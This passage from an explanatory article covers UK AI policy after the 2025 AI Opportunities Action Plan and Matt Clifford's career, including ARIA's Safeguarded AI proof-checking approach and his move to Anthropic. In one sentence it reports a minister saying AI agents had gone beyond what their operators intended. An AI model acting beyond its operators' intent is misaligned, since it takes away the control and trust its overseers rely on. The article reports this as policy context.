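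The government had opened its consultation on 17 December 2024, four weeks before the Action Plan came out, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). Its preferred option was an exception with an opt-out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed it, and Britain dropped it, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Another practical weakness of an opt-out is that creators can't tell whether a developer has respected it unless the developer discloses what it copied.

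Ministers announced on 18 March 2026 that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option, but they have not chosen a replacement. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to ask the government which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when a consultation on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, due that summer, would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. In August the government replied, offering only to look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review.

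The courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Getty Images sued Stability AI for using its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It lost most of the rest in the High Court and took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will leave some questions about AI and copyright unanswered. The creative industries have stopped the reform they feared, but the uncertainty that Clifford complained about remains.

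### Skills and visas

Clifford could not say how many AI workers Britain lacked, because the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020. He asked ministers to measure the gap first (recommendation 14) and then train tens of thousands more people by 2030. Recommendations 15 to 19 cover university courses, apprenticeships, retraining, a scholarship scheme for an initial 100 students, and the shortage of women, who made up 22% of the AI and data science workforce.

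Recommendations 20 to 22 concern a much smaller group, the leading researchers whom countries compete to recruit. Clifford proposed a government headhunting team, more research fellowships and easier entry for graduates of universities such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, which the High Potential Individual visa did not cover. Ministers at first said these graduates could use other visas, but later expanded the High Potential Individual route and began refunding some visa fees. The headhunting team helped AISI grow to more than 100 technical staff.

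The government's best-known skills figure is one million AI courses delivered, towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. The figure doesn't show how many people took the courses or what they learned.

### AISI, regulators and the missing bill

The AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that ministers keep funding AISI and quickly clarify how they would regulate frontier models, without damaging the trust the institute had built with companies (Recommendation 23). Ministers went further in their response, promising to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and saying they intended to make AISI a statutory body. Parliament would then establish the institute and set its duties in law, but this alone would not give AISI the right to demand a model for testing.

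The funding came as £240 million in the 2025 spending review and a further £120 million in October 2026. AISI had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026. The legislation had still not come when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026.

Ministers knew the risks were growing. In September, Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Yet at the Labour conference weeks later, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language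 model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit but probably not prosecution. Narayan's argument is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, since Clifford wanted to remove both obstacles Narayan relied on. Neither obstacle protects Britain from a model trained in California.

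Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has focused on an international agreement on AI. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers, and promised to pursue them through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces a Cabinet committee on AI but no frontier AI bill. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws".

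For AI outside the frontier, Clifford relied on existing regulators. He wanted them to have more money and expertise (25), to help companies try out new products (26 and 27), and to report each year on how they had enabled innovation (28). He suggested that, if this failed, a central body could license AI trials in place of a sector's normal rules and accept liability for the risks. The government has sought evidence on a milder version, a supervised testing scheme called the AI Growth Lab. It has also put £11 million into tools and services for checking that AI systems work as claimed (29).

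### Public services, business and public trust

Recommendations 31 to 46 set out Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method for government. Officials would match new AI abilities to public problems, quickly build or buy small trials, and then spread the ones that worked. To support this, he wanted technical staff to earn at least 75% of private-sector pay (recommendation 36), procurement checks that grew with the size of the contract (38), and software that other departments could reuse (42).

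Some tools have spread. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, and 1,000 officials in 22 councils use Minute, which writes up meetings. Most of the government's figures measure use rather than results. Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle as Technology Secretary, wrote that AI was halving treatment time for stroke patients, but cited no source.

The Action Plan's evidence for adoption is thin in places. Its claim that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time rests on interviews with business leaders. Its claim that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a study by the consultancy Public First. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee derived the same sum from OECD estimates, but as an upper limit after ten years. To encourage private adoption, Clifford proposed working through the government's industrial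 strategy (47), appointing champions for particular industries (48) and helping smaller firms across the country (49). The government has appointed eight champions.

None of the 50 recommendations involves consulting the public on what it wants from AI. Clifford mentioned trust several times, mostly as something that regulation and better testing would produce, and told officials to ask whether every measure helped innovators. The committee shares Clifford's 2023 view that people will not adopt AI they distrust, and adds that recent incidents have damaged confidence. Ministers have since created a unit to study AI's effect on jobs, advised by business and trade union experts, and have promised £10 million a year for such work. This addresses one of the public's main worries but gives people outside those organisations little influence over policy.

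### A British stake in frontier AI

The final recommendation was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. It would invest in companies and offer them compute, public data, help recruiting from abroad and contacts in the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed the technology.

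The government created the unit and backed it with up to £500 million. James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital chairs it. Its early work included £8 million for OpenBind, which produces data for drug discovery. Its main investment phase was due to begin in April 2026. In November it invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

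The unit's funding is small for its task. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £60 million in October, bringing the total to at most £560 million over several years. British AI companies raised £6 billion from investors in 2025, and the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure that year. The unit can buy stakes in promising specialists such as Fractile, but it can't pay for a British rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

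Britain therefore still depends heavily on American companies. The Action Plan lists DeepMind among "local AI winners", although Google owns it, and foreign companies can own the data centres in Growth Zones. Narayan conceded in a comment published with the Chancellor's October announcement that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The same package included a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

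## Adviser to Starmer, chair of ARIA, and the move to Anthropic

On 13 January 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said in a written answer that Clifford would report directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, and bring together a team across Downing Street and DSIT to build up Britain's AI capabilities. The post was unpaid and had a one-year term, but he left at the end of July 2025 for family reasons.

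It is hard to trace particular decisions in those six and a half months to him. Ministers were carrying out a plan he had written, but they made the announcements and his advice was private. He has said most about copyright. In September 2025 he told MPs that he had no part in drafting the government's position, because the consultation opened before he became adviser. But his review for the Action Plan, which ended three months before the consultation opened, had recommended reforming the same law.

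He had also discussed copyright with AI companies, which he called "really open-minded". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), the transcript of that hearing, shows him arguing that Britain could not act alone. He said no company was training large language models in the country, so a stricter law would have to apply to training abroad. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, replied that companies were still training on British data.

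Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, later served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. The government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By then Burnham had set up an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

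### Declared interests

Clifford advised on AI policy while he owned shares in AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists 40 direct investments, four more through a partnership, and six private funds. The companies include Entrepreneur First, the German defence firm Helsing, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells time on AI chips. He also held shares in Faculty, a British AI company that works for government departments. The concern was that he could profit from his own plan to spend public money on compute, AI tools and British AI companies.

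DSIT attached 15 conditions to the adviser post. While he held it, Clifford could not:

- make new investments in companies that worked mainly on AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure
- take part in decisions to buy or sell such investments
- change the size of his existing holdings without written permission from the department's most senior official
- take part in any public procurement decision

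He also had to try to sell his Faculty shares as soon as he reasonably could. He could not sell them for more than their price when he signed the agreement, so he could not profit from any rise while he was adviser. He had sold them all by 24 February 2025. He had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions for ten weeks after leaving the post.

These rules went well beyond disclosure, but Clifford kept his other shares. He had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest, a rule that is hard to apply to someone whose job is to help the whole AI sector grow. The department published his interests late, on 10 October 2024, according to the update log of *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). By then, according to the register, his work as the plan's lead reviewer had been over for five weeks. None of the 15 conditions restricted which company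 he could work for afterwards.

### What the chair of ARIA decides

Clifford remained chair of ARIA throughout. Parliament set up the agency, which was inspired by the American defence research agency DARPA, under a 2022 law. The law directs ARIA to tolerate failure and exempts it from freedom of information requests. ARIA spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, five times as much as the year before, and had research agreements worth £514.1 million in progress, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

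The agency's programme directors are scientists and entrepreneurs who serve for three to five years. They design the research programmes and choose the projects, and the chief executive approves the funding. The board agrees the strategy and the level of risk, oversees the finances and challenges the chief executive. Clifford told MPs that the board "does not get involved at the programme or project level". As chair, he appointed the other executives who sat on the board. Ministers appoint the chief executive, but Clifford was closely involved in the search that led to Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA office director who took over in February 2026.

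ARIA's chair doesn't choose grants but can still learn a lot about the companies and ideas it funds. In 2025–26 the board discussed research programmes, budgets and the agency's plans for using AI in research. At the September 2025 hearing, the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, sat beside Clifford and said ARIA was still developing a policy. A year later, MPs were asking similar questions about Clifford's move to Anthropic.

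### Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme pursues the kind of formal proof that Clifford wrote about in 2022. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, created it as programme director, and Clifford did not design or run it.

The method starts with a world model, a mathematical description of an AI's environment and how the AI's actions change it. A safety specification defines acceptable outcomes in the same mathematical terms. The AI proposes an action with a proof that the action will meet the specification if the world model is right. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. Gur told MPs that the guarantee might be certain or only probabilistic, with a limit on the chance of failure.

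In one project, the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca are studying how AI could control the manufacture of medicines. The world model might describe how temperature affects a batch, and the specification might set the maximum level of impurities. The plant would use the AI's settings only if the verifier accepted the proof that the batch would stay within the limit. Nobody would need to understand how the AI found the settings, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But if the world model left out a chemical reaction that happens in the tank, the medicine could be unsafe even though the proof was valid.

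The programme has since changed direction. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. It then cancelled that part of the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The revised programme is building a wider set of mathematical tools and will test them in cybersecurity. ARIA says it made the change because frontier AI was advancing so quickly. Cybersecurity also suits the method better, because software is already written in a formal language, whereas a chemical plant has to be modelled first.

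Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, is now its director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme thesis, which Ammann revised in *Safeguarded AI*, originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in areas where safety is critical. In his letter for the 2025–26 annual report, Clifford praised ARIA's "bold revisions" to its AI programmes, but the programme's design and results are the work of Dalrymple, Ammann and the teams they fund.

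### The Anthropic job and the resignation

In September 2025 the government reappointed Clifford as chair for a term running to August 2030. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to join the American company Anthropic. They assessed whether he could do both jobs, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and the company could not use information he learned at ARIA.

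News broke on 2 September that Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He would report to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Clifford said in a statement that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects. He said people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

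Anthropic defended the plan for Clifford to stay at ARIA. It said that he would withdraw from any matter involving Anthropic, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement, and that ARIA's executives made the decisions on procurement and programme spending. Figueiredo (2026) reported these assurances in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* on the day of the announcement.

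Onwurah was not persuaded, and on 4 September she wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She called the Anthropic post a "global lobbying role" and the plan "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford leave the room.

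Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. According to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement, and Clifford agreed. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said important questions remained.

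The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford later insisted on X that nobody had asked him to go. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the same facts could support both accounts. Clifford's claim may well be true, but the pressure could still have influenced him. On 2 September he had planned to keep both jobs, with official approval. The main change over the next four days was the public criticism, which very likely explains the timing of his departure.

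### The minister's safeguards

McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered Onwurah's questions about ARIA on 18 September. His letter set out stricter safeguards for the transition:

- Clifford would withdraw from any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He would not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA would take care over what it shared with him.
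- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- He would not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures. The ban on partnerships was the firmest of them, because outsiders could see whether ARIA had broken it. Most of the others depended on Clifford to recognise a conflict and report it.

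McDonald described the August assessment but did not include it in his letter. He also did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve. Given ARIA's work, this one seems to have been too serious, at least for a term lasting until 2030. The agency was funding AI hardware, secure co-operation between AI agents, and 12 projects on AI systems that run scientific experiments. A chair who withdrew from every decision that could help a leading AI company would have missed much of the board's business.

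McDonald said his department would start looking for a successor during the transition. It is unclear who has chaired ARIA since 6 November.

### Lobbying and sovereign AI

The critics' main objection concerned Clifford's access to government, not only ARIA. Darling's (2026) openDemocracy article, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, argued that British start-ups would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official who mattered. Darling wrote that Clifford had gained this access because he was supposed to champion those start-ups against the big American companies. Sunak was already working with Anthropic.

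Darling also feared that Clifford would see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling named four start-ups it had acquired, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million. This was a stronger objection to Clifford staying at ARIA than the fear that he would steer grants to his employer. Anthropic's defence that ARIA's executives control spending does not address his access to information, and he would still know what he had seen even if he recused himself from a decision.

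An older complaint concerned ARIA's links with American technology companies. Darling cited an investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale, which found that an eighth of the agency's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. ARIA says the investors and other groups it pays to help turn research into companies must do that work in Britain, and that it puts no money into their investment funds. Fisher said that keeping science companies in the country was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). ARIA's board did not choose who received the money.

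Clifford's supporters saw the move as good for Britain. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, a trade body for British technology start-ups, joked that Clifford would keep Anthropic "the most British-coded major lab". His welcome is some evidence against Darling's claim that start-ups would suffer, though a trade body has reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI company. In Clifford's defence, he told officials about the job before it was announced and had left Downing Street 13 months before taking it. ARIA's board already included Max Jaderberg, an executive at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, but he was not the chair and his job was not to win over governments.

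The move is harder to reconcile with Clifford's own case for sovereign AI. Five months before he joined Anthropic, which sells AI, he warned against relying on the open market for the technology. He may be able to persuade Anthropic to invest more in Britain, but his job is to represent the company if its interests diverge from the country's.

Resigning from ARIA ended his access to its confidential information, but he kept the contacts and knowledge of government that worried Darling. McDonald has asked officials to consider stronger rules on conflicts of interest in his department. In his letter, he mentions no limits on lobbying by people who have left public posts.
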